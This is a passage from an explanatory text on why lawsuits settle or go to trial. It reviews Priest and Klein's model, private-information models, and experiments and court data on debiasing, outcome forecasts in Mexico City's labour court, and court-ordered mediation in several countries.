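Klerman and Lee estimate that around two-thirds of lawsuits in the United States settle, and report that in other countries the rate is often 20% or lower. Judges dismiss many of the remaining cases or decide them by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. In 1984, Priest and Klein mistakenly inferred that 99% of American cases settled because only about 1% reached trial.

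In other cases the defendant never responds, and the court gives the plaintiff a default judgment. In England and Wales, 93% of the 1.2 million judgments in 2025 were by default, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Defendants contested only 279,000 claims, and there was about one trial for every five defended claims. Many of the undefended claims were for small debts. In the last quarter of 2025, claims for less than £500 made up about 42% of all new claims.

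The trial rate and the settlement rate are both poor measures of how often bargaining fails. If two companies negotiate for a year, fail to agree and then get a summary judgment, their talks failed just as much as if a jury had decided the case, but the trial rate leaves out their case. Subtracting the settlement rate from 100% includes such cases, but it also includes unanswered debt claims. When a debtor ignores a £300 claim, nobody has bargained, so there is no failure to agree of the kind the theories try to explain.

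### The cost of a trial relative to the stake

A case goes to trial only if the gap between the two sides' forecasts exceeds the costs that a settlement would save, as a fraction of the sum at stake. Priest and Klein put that fraction at one third because American plaintiffs' lawyers usually take a third of what their clients receive. Klerman and Lee reject that estimate because it includes fees that clients would owe even after settling, which makes it too high, and omits the defendant's costs, which makes it too low. The examples below assume costs of $15,000 a side on a $100,000 claim, as in earlier sections, so the gap must exceed 30 percentage points.

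### Why tried cases cluster near the legal standard

Priest and Klein's model places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. For road accidents, the line runs from very careful driving to very careless driving, and the decision standard is the point where driving becomes negligent. The plaintiff would win every case beyond that point and lose every case short of it.

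Both sides know where the standard is, but each estimates the defendant's conduct with some error. One driver's witness may remember a speed of 30 miles an hour and the other's may remember 40. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and each side knows how large they typically are. Each side then uses its own estimate to calculate the probability that the conduct really fell beyond the standard.

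Klerman and Lee give an example that measures distances along the line in standard deviations of these errors. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the standard, the plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is 50%. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation below that, the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 16%. The gap is 34 points, so the $100,000 claim goes to trial. If the plaintiff's estimate is instead two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant's is three, they disagree about the facts as much as before, but the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 2.2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. Both expect the claim to fail, so they settle.

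The table below shows how often cases at each distance from the standard go to trial, assuming that both sides' errors are random and that they go to trial whenever the gap is more than 30 points.

| True distance from the standard, on either side | Share of cases that go to trial |
|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 25% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.6% |

Most tried cases are therefore close, some just beyond the standard and others just short of it. This leads to Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as litigants' errors shrink relative to the spread of disputes. If disputes are also spread along the line in a bell curve, the prediction holds even when the law is so strict that plaintiffs would win only 16% of them if all went to trial.

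| Typical error compared with the spread of disputes | Share of disputes that go to trial | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15% | 22% |
| Half | 8% | 31% |
| A quarter | 4% | 39% |
| A twentieth | 0.9% | 48% |

When errors are small, the two sides can seriously disagree only about disputes very near the standard, and almost as many of these fall just beyond it as just short of it. When errors are large, cases further from the standard also go to trial, and in this example most of those are losing ones.

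The plaintiffs' win rate gets very close to 50% only when almost no cases go to trial. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to this point because they believed that 99% of cases settled. If the settlement rate is about two-thirds, litigants must make larger errors than a 99% rate implies, and the 50% figure has little bearing on actual courts. The figure also assumes that both sides have equal stakes. If a doctor has more to lose from a finding of malpractice than the patient has to gain, she will settle all but her stronger cases, and plaintiffs will win fewer than half of the trials.

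Priest and Klein supported their predictions with diagrams and simulations. Lee and Klerman published the first formal proofs in 2016, confirming that if both sides have equal stakes, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' errors vanish. Under a second version of the prediction, this win rate is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. Lee and Klerman found that this version holds only for some distributions of disputes.

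Priest and Klein's formula for each side's beliefs is also wrong. Gelbach (2013) points out in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* that the formula ignores how common strong cases are. In the example, about five claims in six would fail at trial, so a plaintiff whose case looks borderline should put the chance of winning below 50%. In the model, and in both tables above, the plaintiff puts it at exactly 50%.

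### When one side knows more

Other economists developed models of litigation based on private information at about the same time as Priest and Klein. In the simplest models, one side knows the odds of winning at trial and the other makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, much like the union that makes a high demand to find out what a firm can afford.

Suppose that half the defendants facing $100,000 claims know they have an 80% chance of losing at trial, and the other half know they have a 20% chance. The plaintiffs cannot tell which kind they face, and a trial costs each side $15,000 in fees. If a plaintiff demands $35,000, every defendant will pay, because even the stronger ones expect a trial to cost them $20,000 in damages plus their fees. If the plaintiff demands $95,000, only the weaker ones will pay. The others will go to trial, where the plaintiff gets $5,000 on average after fees.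 Demanding $95,000 therefore brings in $50,000 on average, so plaintiffs choose it over $35,000. Half the cases go to trial, and the plaintiffs win 20% of those.

If instead the plaintiffs know the odds and the defendants make the offers, a defendant's best offer is $5,000, which only plaintiffs with weak claims accept. The strong claims go to trial, and the plaintiffs win 80% of them. In both versions, plaintiffs would win half the disputes if all of them went to trial, but their actual win rate at trial depends on which side is better informed.

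Keith Hylton argued in 1993 that the better-informed side will generally win more often at trial. In 1996 Steven Shavell proved that a model like this one can produce any win rate, depending on the mix of cases. In the first version above, settlement moves the win rate away from one half, from 50% to 20%. Like Priest and Klein's model, the private-information models imply that cases that reach trial differ from cases that settle.

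### Testing whether tried cases are typical

The best evidence that tried cases are not typical comes from studies that also examined settled ones. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims and judge whether the care had involved an error. Klerman and Lee consider this study perhaps the best test. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Weaker claims were therefore more than twice as likely as stronger ones to be tried.

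In Priest and Klein's model, parties with equal stakes and no bias settle clearly hopeless claims as well as clearly good ones. The malpractice result fits the private-information model in which the defendant knows more than the plaintiff, since a doctor who knows she made no mistake has little reason to pay. It also fits Priest and Klein's exception for doctors with a reputation to protect. To decide between these explanations, the researchers would have needed to know what each doctor believed and how much losing would have harmed her.

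Klerman compared settled and tried cases in another way, using records of private criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England. Parties could settle these cases early in the century, but judges later stopped recognising the settlements and asked juries for verdicts anyway. This probably surprised the parties for a while, so they had settled without expecting a verdict. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in one group and 37% in the other. Klerman and Lee report in their review that the tried cases had the higher figure, but also that plaintiffs won few of the trials, so it is unclear which group had the higher rate. Either way, the settled cases were very different from the tried ones.

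Two studies of the sums at stake reached different results. Leandra Lederman found that cases in the American tax court were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake. The condition for trial predicts this if legal costs rise more slowly than the stake. But when Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee studied confidential records from lawyers in New York City, they found that trial awards, counting zero for plaintiffs who lost, had nearly the same average and distribution as settlements. Klerman and Lee know of only one model in which settlements and trial awards would not differ, and they present the finding as unusual. Most of the evidence suggests that tried cases are a biased sample, but the bias may be small for some kinds of lawsuit.

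### Testing the 50% prediction

Many researchers have tested whether plaintiffs win half of all trials, and nearly all have found that they don't. Klerman and Lee cite about half a dozen such studies, including one by Yun-chien Chang and William Hubbard on courts where few lawsuits settle. These results do not refute Priest and Klein, because their prediction concerns courts where litigants make tiny errors and have equal stakes. Researchers have rarely been able to confirm either condition, and litigants' errors are unlikely to be tiny in a country where most contested cases never settle.

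Joel Waldfogel ran a better test in 1995. He compared groups of cases to see how the plaintiffs' win rate varied with the share that went to trial. Where about 10% of cases went to trial, the win rate was close to 50%. Where many more did, it was often far from 50%. This pattern, also shown in the second table above, is the strongest evidence for the prediction, though the prediction holds only for cases that rarely reach trial.

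In 1996 Daniel Kessler and two colleagues examined which types of case departed from a 50% win rate for plaintiffs, and why. Plaintiffs won 3.8 percentage points less often when the defendant had more at stake, as Priest and Klein had predicted, but a difference that large could well have arisen by chance. Other features of the cases explained more of the variation, including whether one side had private information and whether the parties disagreed about damages instead of liability. Priest and Klein's model leaves out private information. The results suggest that both their model and theories based on private information apply, perhaps to different kinds of dispute.

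Priest and Klein also claimed that we can't infer anything about the law or the quality of claims from win rates, because settlement would cancel out the effect of a change in either. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue tested this in 1995, using employment discrimination cases. They expected workers to bring weaker claims during recessions, because people who can't find another job are more likely to sue. If settlement cancelled out differences in quality, plaintiffs would have won as often during recessions as at other times. They won less often, so settlement does not filter out all the weak claims.

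Klerman and Lee conclude that Priest and Klein were right that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. The evidence that win rates at trial tend towards 50% is weak, and some of it contradicts the idea. Klerman and Lee also think it is probably false that nothing can be learned from win rates. Anyone who uses verdicts to study a kind of dispute, including to estimate how over-optimistic its litigants are, therefore has to consider what the cases that never reached trial were like.

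### Why win rates can rarely identify the cause

Gelbach argues that researchers can rarely use verdicts to tell the theories apart. He proved that any of these litigation models can be rewritten as a version of Priest and Klein's if costs and stakes vary from case to case. In the earlier example, the defendants know the odds but the plaintiffs can't tell the cases apart, so the plaintiffs always put their chance of winning at 50%. The defendants who go to trial put the plaintiff's chance at 20%. On a $100,000 claim, that 30-point gap is worth $30,000. If settling would save the two sides $28,000, the gap is enough to cause a trial, so the divergent-expectations rule predicts trials in the same half of the cases. A researcher with the court records would see the same trials and verdicts under either theory.

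Shavell suggested that plaintiffs' tendency to win 50% of trials depended on litigants being very accurate and equally well informed. Gelbach shows that even those conditions do not determine the win rate. Suppose that in 98 of every 100 disputes both sides are certain of the result, and right, so they settle. In one of the other two, the plaintiff expects an 80% chance of winning and the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 20%, so they go to trial. In the last, the estimates are reversed and they settle easily. If the defendants in the tried cases are right about the odds, plaintiffs win 20% of trials. If the plaintiffs are right, they win 80%. If both sides were instead certain and right in 998 of every 1,000 disputes, their forecasts would be more accurate overall, but the win rate at trial would not change.

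In an earlier article, Klerman and Lee argued that changes in the win rate could still be useful, because plaintiffs should win more trials after the law becomes more favourable to them. A numerical example illustrates Gelbach's reply. Suppose that defendants know the odds and plaintiffs make a single demand. The claim is for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $12,000. A third of defendants have a 20% chance of losing, a third have a 50% chance and a third have an 80% chance. Plaintiffs do best by demanding $92,000, which only the defendants with an 80% chance of losing pay. The others go to trial, where plaintiffs win 35% of the time.

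Then the law changes in the plaintiffs' favour, and three-quarters of the 20% cases become stronger. The effect on the win rate depends on how much stronger they become.

| | Plaintiffs' best demand | Share of cases tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $92,000 | 67% | 35% |
| The improved cases rise to 80% | $92,000 | 42% | 44% |
| The improved cases rise to 50% | $62,000 | 8% | 20% |

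In the last row, so many defendants have a 50% chance of losing that plaintiffs do better by lowering their demand and settling with them too. Only the weakest claims are left for trial, so the win rate falls from 35% to 20% even though the law has improved for plaintiffs. Klerman and Lee's argument depends on assumptions that rule out this kind of shift, and Gelbach thinks these come close to assuming that settlement doesn't matter. In their version of Priest and Klein's model, Klerman and Lee assume that the distribution of disputes has a mathematical property that a normal curve has but an almost identical-looking Student's t curve lacks. That makes the assumption hard to check, but it doesn't mean the win rate would usually move the wrong way. Siegelman and Donohue found that it moved in the expected direction when weaker claims came to court.

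Gelbach also considered unusually complete records, which would include both sides' stakes and costs, the share of cases tried and the win rate. If litigants' forecasts are right on average, such records could sometimes rule out the idea that cases go to trial only when no settlement would suit both sides. But if 10% of disputes go to trial and the stakes are equal, one of his two tests can rule it out only if the costs that a settlement would save exceed 90% of the sum at stake. At the federal trial rate of 0.4%, they would have to exceed 99.6%. Few lawsuits can be that expensive relative to what they are worth. Even a case that passed the test would not conclusively rule out the idea, because the litigants' forecasts might be biased.

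Better evidence would have to show what the parties knew and believed before the verdict. Expert reviews like Studdert and Mello's show which settled claims were strong, but not what either side thought of them. Gelbach describes how the private-information and optimism theories predict directly observable differences in how litigants respond to shared information. In a private-information model, a plaintiff who learned what the defendant knew would change her estimate, and the two forecasts would move closer together. Optimistic litigants already know the same facts but disagree about how a court will judge them, so sharing information would not change their forecasts. To test this, a researcher would need to record both sides' forecasts, have each side disclose its evidence, and record the forecasts again before the case settled or went to trial.

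## Whether correcting the parties' beliefs brings settlement

If mistaken beliefs cause impasse, correcting them should produce more settlements. An experimenter can test this by trying to correct the parties' beliefs in a randomly chosen set of disputes and leaving the rest alone. But extra settlements alone would not show that mistaken beliefs had caused the impasses, because the intervention could have worked in some other way. The experimenter also has to check that the beliefs changed, and by enough to explain the extra settlements.

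### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues ran such a test in 1997, using the Texas motorcycle case. The 98 MBA students who took part, 70 from the University of Chicago and 28 from the University of Pennsylvania, bargained in 49 pairs for points toward their grade in a negotiation class. In 23 of the pairs, both students received an extra instruction after learning their roles and reading the file, which said that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then disappointed by the judge's award. They were asked to write those weaknesses down. Neither the opponent nor the judge saw the list, so the students had no tactical reason to leave anything out.

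| | Ordinary instructions (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average rounds to settle, counting failure as seven | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees, both sides together | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's forecast of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Nine pairs failed to settle under the ordinary instructions, but only one failed after listing weaknesses. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain because there were so few pairs. The true rise in the settlement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percentage points.

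Across both groups, the forecasts differed by an average of $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among pairs who did not. The larger gap left room for a deal only in the first round.

The change in forecasts does not fully explain the extra settlements. Listing weaknesses removed the tendency of forecasts to favour each student's own side, but the forecasts still varied widely. The published standard errors imply that the gaps between partners' forecasts had a standard deviation of about $29,000 in the listing group and $20,000 in the other. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about six of the 23 listing pairs still had a wider gap than the average pair under the ordinary instructions, yet only one listing pair failed to settle. Babcock and colleagues also found that pairs with wider gaps no longer took longer to settle in the listing group. Writing the list may have made students more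 willing to compromise as well as less biased. If so, listing weaknesses is more useful as a remedy, but the experiment is weaker evidence that biased forecasts caused the failures.

Students may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Babcock and colleagues reply that grades gave everyone a reason to pursue the best deal. But the instruction told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher than they expect. A sensible student might change a forecast because of that advice, without thinking any harder about the case.

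In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, telling bargainers about the bias changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate, which suggests that the advice was not enough. The bargainers expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were not. Similarly, in research on other errors of judgment, telling people about hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, did not reduce it, while asking people for arguments against their own predictions reduced overconfidence. Someone who feels unbiased sees nothing to correct after a warning, but a list puts specific contrary facts in front of them. Spamann reads Eigen and Listokin's moot-court results as evidence that legal training does not have the same effect, even though it makes students study both sides of an argument.

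The effect of listing weaknesses on settlement is often cited, but the evidence for it is a single result from 49 pairs. The measured effect may well be too large, since Hippel and Hoeppner's 2019 replication of the experiment on when people learn their roles found a much smaller effect than the original. Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov (2012), in *Playing against an Apparent Opponent*, call listing weaknesses one of the few effective procedures, but note that people can use it only once a dispute has begun. In a wider review, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, Landeo (2014) concludes that self-serving bias generally persists despite attempts to remove it.

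A litigant may also have reasons not to want their own beliefs corrected. In the $100,000 claim with costs of $15,000 a side, suppose the plaintiff thinks the chance of the claim succeeding is 70% and the defendant thinks it is 50%. They can settle for between $55,000 and $65,000, and would settle at $60,000 if they split the difference. If only the plaintiff's estimate drops to 60%, the range widens to between $45,000 and $65,000 and the midpoint falls to $55,000. A deal becomes easier, but the plaintiff gets $5,000 less from it. In the model by Landeo and colleagues, bias likewise helps litigants stick to tough positions, although a plaintiff who knows more than the defendant about the losses is worse off for being biased.

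### Forecasts for litigants in Mexico City

Mexico City's labour court provided a test with real litigants. It receives more than 35,000 cases a year and concludes fewer than 30,000. Nearly all are brought by dismissed workers who say they did not get their severance pay. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) surveyed both sides of ongoing cases. On average, workers put their chance of winning at 79% and employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%, which adds up to 147%. Going by past cases, the workers' chance was only 41%. More than half of the workers who won a judgment never collected anything.

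The researchers built statistical models from the court's finished cases, about 5,000 in the later phases, and used them to print a one-page forecast for each dispute. The first version gave the probability of each outcome and the average amount workers recovered in it. The second gave the expected settlement and what each side risked by refusing it. Workers saw how often similar workers recovered nothing, and employers saw what firms paid on average when workers won. An assistant spent about five minutes explaining the page.

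In the first phase, in 2016, the researchers randomly chose cases in one section of the court to get a forecast, whatever stage the case had reached. In the second, they randomly chose hearing days in five sections and gave forecasts at the first hearing. In the third, they gave forecasts to dismissed workers who came to the court for advice before hiring a lawyer. The table shows settlements on the day of the hearing for the first two phases, and within about two months for the third.

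| Phase | Settled without a forecast | Increase with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First, all cases | 6% | 5 points |
| First, worker at the hearing | 19% | 15.5 points |
| Second, all cases | 16% | 3.9 points |
| Second, worker at the hearing | 27% | 14.1 points |
| Third, before filing a lawsuit | 39% | 6.4 points |

The second phase serves as a replication of the first, and the estimates are similar. On its own, the second-phase increase is just short of statistical significance even at the 10% level, but the combined results for workers who attended are significant at the 5% level. Three and a half years later, when almost 90% of the cases had ended, workers who had received a forecast in person were still about 11 percentage points more likely to have settled. The forecasts had therefore led to additional settlements, instead of merely bringing forward ones that would have happened anyway.

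Sadka and colleagues later tested whether attention from researchers explained the result by giving other litigants a leaflet advertising the court's free conciliation service. The leaflet had no effect on settlement. The parties did not simply adopt the forecast either. Among cases that settled, 29% of those given a forecast ended within 25% of the predicted sum, compared with 24% of those not given one.

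### Lawyers who do not pass the forecast on

When only the lawyers were at the hearing, the forecast had almost no effect on settlement, either that day or in the following years. Lawyers for both sides nearly always attended, but workers came to only 18% of hearings. If lawyers had passed the forecast on to absent clients, it should have led to some later settlements, but there was no sign of any.

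Two findings count against the idea that the forecast looked more powerful with workers present only because they attend mainly when a deal is already close. Among cases without a forecast, those in which the worker had attended were no longer significantly more likely to have settled after three and a half years. Workers were also more likely to attend hearings at certain times of day, which the court assigned at random. When the researchers used this random assignment to adjust for who came, the estimated effect of the forecast barely changed.

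Among workers with private lawyers, receiving a forecast in person raised same-day settlement by 19 percentage points. The forecast had no significant effect among clients of public lawyers, but they made up only about a tenth of the cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Private lawyers usually charge about 2,000 pesos to file a case and take 30% of whatever the worker recovers, while public lawyers earn a salary and charge nothing.

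A lawyer paid a share of the proceeds has a reason to want a large award, but may be more willing than the client to wait for it. Suppose an employer offers 20,000 pesos now, and continuing the case would give an even chance of 60,000 pesos in two years. The typical worker in the survey valued money a year away at a third less than money today, which makes the uncertain award worth about 13,300 pesos now, less than the offer. A lawyer who discounts the future by 10% a year values the same award at about 24,800 pesos and would rather continue. The worker also has only one case, while the median lawyer in the survey had more than 30 and could offset losses in some with wins in others.

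Sadka and colleagues think that lawyers withheld the forecasts for reasons like these. The lawyers may instead have explained the page badly, but the researchers think this is unlikely because the page was so simple. Either way, the most important gap in knowledge was between one party and its own lawyer. Ashenfelter and Johnson describe a similar gap within the union, between leaders who know what the firm can pay and members who don't.

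It is harder to say whether the forecasts worked by correcting beliefs. In the third phase, workers initially put their chance of winning at 89%. After reading the forecast, they lowered it by six percentage points on average, and only 30% lowered it at all. The researchers had few answers from the comparison group to set against this change, because they stopped asking that group the question twice when the repetition annoyed people. A small average change can still settle disputes that were already near agreement. But most workers remained far more hopeful than past cases justified, so the experiment does not show what would happen if both sides' forecasts were accurate.

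In the version published in 2024, Sadka and colleagues present the results as the first experimental evidence from live court cases that reducing differences in information reduces delay. The results also fit the optimism account, since workers learned from the printed forecast something about their chances that their own hopes had obscured. The forecast changes both what people know and how hopeful they are, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

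More settlements do not necessarily benefit the people who settle. In the first two phases, forecasts raised the share of cases that settled by 6.5 percentage points and lowered the share in which a ruling gave the worker nothing by about as much. The average sum that workers received, adjusted for delay, did not change detectably. Workers who got the forecast in person gained on a measure that gives more weight to small sums, which suggests that modest payments replaced losses while a few workers gave up large awards. In the third phase, workers who saw a forecast were less likely to report two months later that they couldn't pay for food or basic services.

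### Experience as a neutral judge

Another possible remedy is to let people judge a dispute from outside before they take a side. Halko and Miettinen (2016), in *From ideals to deals*, tested this with 194 people at a Finnish university. Two players had to share €12, and one already had €6 while the other had nothing. Each made a demand, and if the demands totalled more than €12, both players lost everything, including the €6. Two other players acted as arbitrators, each proposing a split. The players changed roles between rounds, so some had been arbitrators before they first bargained.

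The two obvious ideas of a fair split were to take €6 each, or to give the poorer player €9 and the richer one €3, leaving both with €9. When players could dictate the split themselves, former arbitrators chose divisions further from what arbitrators proposed than players without that experience did, although having been an arbitrator might be expected to make someone more even-handed.

Richer players who had been arbitrators demanded less in bargaining than richer players who had not, but poorer players' demands did not differ significantly. Judging may have helped richer players anticipate what the other side would claim, so that they asked for less when a clash would be expensive, without making them think that less was fair. In the Texas case, by contrast, people who judged the file before learning their roles had formed a neutral opinion of the dispute they went on to negotiate, and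 they settled far more often, at least in the original experiment.

### When more information makes agreement harder

Legal rules often require each side to show the other its evidence, on the theory that shared facts bring their forecasts closer together. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Loewenstein and Moore, 2004) reports a bargaining experiment that supports this theory only for some kinds of information. When the shared information had one obvious interpretation, the two sides' expectations converged. When it could be interpreted in several ways, their expectations moved further apart and they took longer to settle. The simple optimism account in the previous section does not explain these changes, because it implies that sharing evidence would leave the forecasts where they were.

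This distinction may help explain why Mexico City's forecasts brought settlements while the wider exchange of evidence in California did not visibly reduce litigants' errors. A forecast that gives a probability and a sum of money leaves little room for differing interpretations, although a worker can still believe that her own case is better than average. With a bundle of witness statements, each side can remember some parts and discount others. Exchanging evidence also costs more than providing a forecast, because lawyers have to collect and read the documents.

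Information can also obstruct a deal by showing people that they are being treated badly. In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, Kessler, Huang and Niederle found that when players in a version of the ultimatum game had less information, proposers became less generous and the other players were more likely to accept unfair offers. Withholding information therefore made agreement more likely partly at the expense of the people who lacked it. A court that withheld facts to encourage settlement would risk the same result.

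## Whether mediation and arbitration rules bring settlement

A court can also change how the parties bargain without changing the facts of the case. It can send them to a mediator, who helps them look for a deal but can't impose one, or to an arbitrator, who decides the matter if they can't agree.

### What a mediator can change

In the first section, two litigants who bluffed about their limits went to trial, although any sum between $55,000 and $65,000 would have suited both. A mediator who spoke to each privately might have learned their real limits and suggested $60,000, without telling either what the other had said. England's compulsory mediation for small claims relies heavily on private messages, because it takes place by telephone and the parties do not speak to each other, according to Legal Futures' *MoJ rules out any exemptions to small claims mediation plan*. But a plaintiff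 who expects the mediator to split the difference has a reason to bluff to the mediator too. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to every voluntary procedure, so even a good mediator will miss some worthwhile deals.

A mediator can also present a proposal as their own, which avoids reactive devaluation, and can help a party save face. A union leader who has promised never to give in to the employer may be able to accept a figure from a neutral person that they could not accept from the employer. A mediator can also make each side more realistic by pointing out the weak parts of its case. *Litigation and the Timing of Settlement*, a study of commercial disputes in Slovenia, treats both mediation and the first court session as occasions when the parties refine their expectations.

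### Why a high settlement rate proves little

Mediation services usually advertise the share of their cases that settle. In most of the studies that *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* reviews, that share was between 47% and 78%. These rates don't show whether mediation brings settlement, because many of the cases might have settled anyway. *Evaluation of Effect of Court-Ordered Mediation* (2003) reports that about 90% of civil cases in Indiana settled, and that mediated cases settled less often.

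Comparing people who chose mediation with people who didn't is also misleading, because the volunteers may already have been readier to make a deal. Suppose that 40 of every 100 lawsuits are easy, with a 90% chance of settling, and 60 are hard, with a 40% chance. If the parties in 30 easy cases and 10 hard ones volunteer for mediation, and mediation has no effect, about 78% of the volunteers' cases will settle, compared with 48% of the rest.

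Random assignment removes this problem. The Resolution Systems Institute's *An Evaluation of the ADR Pilot Project* describes an American pilot in which researchers randomly sent 170 cases to mediation and 156 to ordinary litigation. Parties in another 87 cases asked for mediation and got it, and the researchers kept those cases in a separate group. Such studies are uncommon. Sadka and colleagues cite a count of 50 randomised studies in the American legal system between 1963 and 2015, most of them about mediation and other alternatives to trial.

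### Trials of court-ordered mediation

A court in Baltimore ordered mediation in some workers' compensation disputes and not in others. According to the Resolution Systems Institute's *The Effects of Court-Ordered Mediation in Workers' Compensation Cases*, 82.5% of the cases with an order had ended by the scheduled trial date, compared with 70.2% of those without. About a quarter of the cases with an order ended within four months, compared with 12% of the others, but there was no difference in speed over longer periods.

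Such trials measure the effect of ordering mediation, not the effect of attending it. In a North Carolina programme that the Resolution Systems Institute also describes, three counties randomly assigned 254 cases to mediation and 244 to a group excluded from it, but only 49% of the mediation group met a mediator. If the order had raised the settlement rate by 5 percentage points, the effect on those who attended would have been about 10 points, provided the order had no effect on the rest.

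Assigning a case to mediation may help it settle even before the session takes place. Vidal, Kaasa and Harmon (2019) studied a court programme in which 78% of the cases assigned to mediation settled. According to the Resolution Systems Institute's summary, 45% settled before the session, 12% at it and 21% afterwards. An approaching session may make lawyers read the file and talk to each other earlier than they would have. If so, much of the programme's effect comes from the deadline, and the mediator's skill matters less. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the early settlements the programme caused.

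In a larger evaluation of programmes in six federal district courts, neither mediation nor early neutral evaluation, in which an outside lawyer gives both sides an opinion of the case, had a clear effect on how long cases took or what they cost. They also did not change lawyers' views of how fairly the courts managed their cases. The Resolution Systems Institute's *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation* also reports that the programmes seemed to make a settlement involving money more likely. A programme can therefore change how cases end without saving much time or money, which is plausible if most cases would have ended without a trial anyway and the lawyers had already done most of the work.

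The newest quasi-random evidence comes from India, where judges in special commercial courts must offer mediation before a trial can begin. A computer assigns each case to a judge, so litigants can't choose one who favours settlement. Rao, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *Towards win-win*, used court records from Delhi and Bengaluru for 2020 to 2023 and scored each judge by how often that judge's other cases settled. When the score was one standard deviation higher, a case was about 18 percentage points more likely to settle and 8.4 points less likely to still be pending.

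That is a large effect, but it reflects the judge as well as the mediation. The same judge hears the case if the talks fail, so a litigant may settle because this judge's trials are slow or unpredictable. Rao and colleagues checked some other explanations, such as how well a judge cites precedent, but couldn't check them all.

They also matched the cases to company accounts. Plaintiff firms that drew a settlement-prone judge had quarterly profits 18% higher, while defendants' profits fell by about 30% at first, then partly recovered. Rao and colleagues call this a win-win because the defendants might have done worse at trial. Much of it looks more like debtors paying sooner, and defendants that gain from delay have no reason to want that. Banks and other financial firms sued by their borrowers, often to stop them from seizing assets, were less likely to settle before a settlement-prone judge.

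### Compulsory schemes

Several governments have made mediation compulsory without waiting for trials like these. In May 2021 the courts service in England first changed its online claims system so that people had to opt out of mediation instead of opting in (HMCTS, 2023). Mediation was free, but uptake rose only from 17% to 21%, according to Small Claims Court Genie's *HMCTS review of the small claims mediation service*. Mediation became compulsory in 2024. *Mediation* (Sackman, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the justice minister, gives the results for August 2024 to August 2025. The table compares them with figures for a Scottish service to which courts referred cases without compelling anyone to mediate, taken from the Kluwer Mediation Blog's *A nudge to mediate* (2023).

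| | England and Wales, compulsory | Scotland, voluntary (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 81,206 | 314 |
| Mediations held | 56,268 | 167 |
| Settled, as a share of mediations | 35% | 75% |
| Settled, as a share of referrals | 24% | 40% |

When settlements are counted as a share of referrals, more than half of the gap between the two services disappears, because the Scottish parties who were least likely to agree mostly stayed away. The schemes also differ in size and in how they work, so the rest of the gap doesn't measure the effect of compulsion. Parties to the English scheme need only turn up, and the mediator doesn't judge whether they took part seriously.

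The English figures have no comparison group, and Sackman promised a formal evaluation for the summer of 2026. Before the scheme began, the government assumed that it would remove between 15% and 55% of small-claims hearings, a range too wide to be a useful forecast. The 35% rate falls within that range, but some of those claims would have settled without mediation. Between April and June 2026 the median small claim still took 41.0 weeks to reach a hearing, 0.7 weeks longer than a year before, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly*. New claims had risen by 11%, so the wait might have been even longer without mediation.

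In Italy, parties to many kinds of dispute must try mediation before they can sue, but most cases end without agreement. The Italian Ministry of Justice's *Civil Mediation* (2026) counts about 163,000 mediations registered in 2025, 78% of them compulsory. The other side appeared in 54.8% of cases, and 30.6% of those ended in agreement, or about one in six of all cases. When both sides chose to continue after the first meeting, they agreed 53.1% of the time. But even in a compulsory scheme, continuing is voluntary, so those parties may have been more willing to settle from the start.

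Since April 2025, South Africa's busiest courts, in Gauteng province, have required mediation before parties can get a trial date. According to TimesLIVE's *Court backlogs push mediation into the legal mainstream* (2026), a senior judge said that more than 85% of trial matters settled without it, so mediation can prevent a trial in at most about 15% of them. The main benefit it could bring is speed, but reports on the wait for trial conflict. TimesLIVE reports trial dates as late as 2031, while Mondaq's *Civil Law Update Seminar 2026* reports that the wait has fallen to about six months. Lawyers at that seminar also complained that some parties attended mediation only to tick a box. Many others ignored mediation notices, and a separate court now has some 16,000 matters pending, many of them applications to make people comply.

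### How an uncertain award makes room for a deal

An arbitrator's decision binds the parties, so arbitration can replace a strike. For this reason, American states often use it for police officers and firefighters, who may not strike. But because arbitration removes much of the harm from failing to agree, it also removes much of the reason to agree.

Uncertainty about the award is the main remaining reason to settle. Suppose a police union and a city both expect an arbitrator to award a salary of $50,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If neither minds risk and a hearing costs nothing, the only deal that suits both is exactly $50,000, and neither gains from it. But if each would give up $2,000 to avoid the gamble, the union will accept as little as $48,000 and the city will pay up to $52,000. In the usual formula, the amount each side would give up grows with the square of the standard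 deviation, so doubling the standard deviation would raise that amount to $8,000 and widen the bargaining range to between $42,000 and $58,000.

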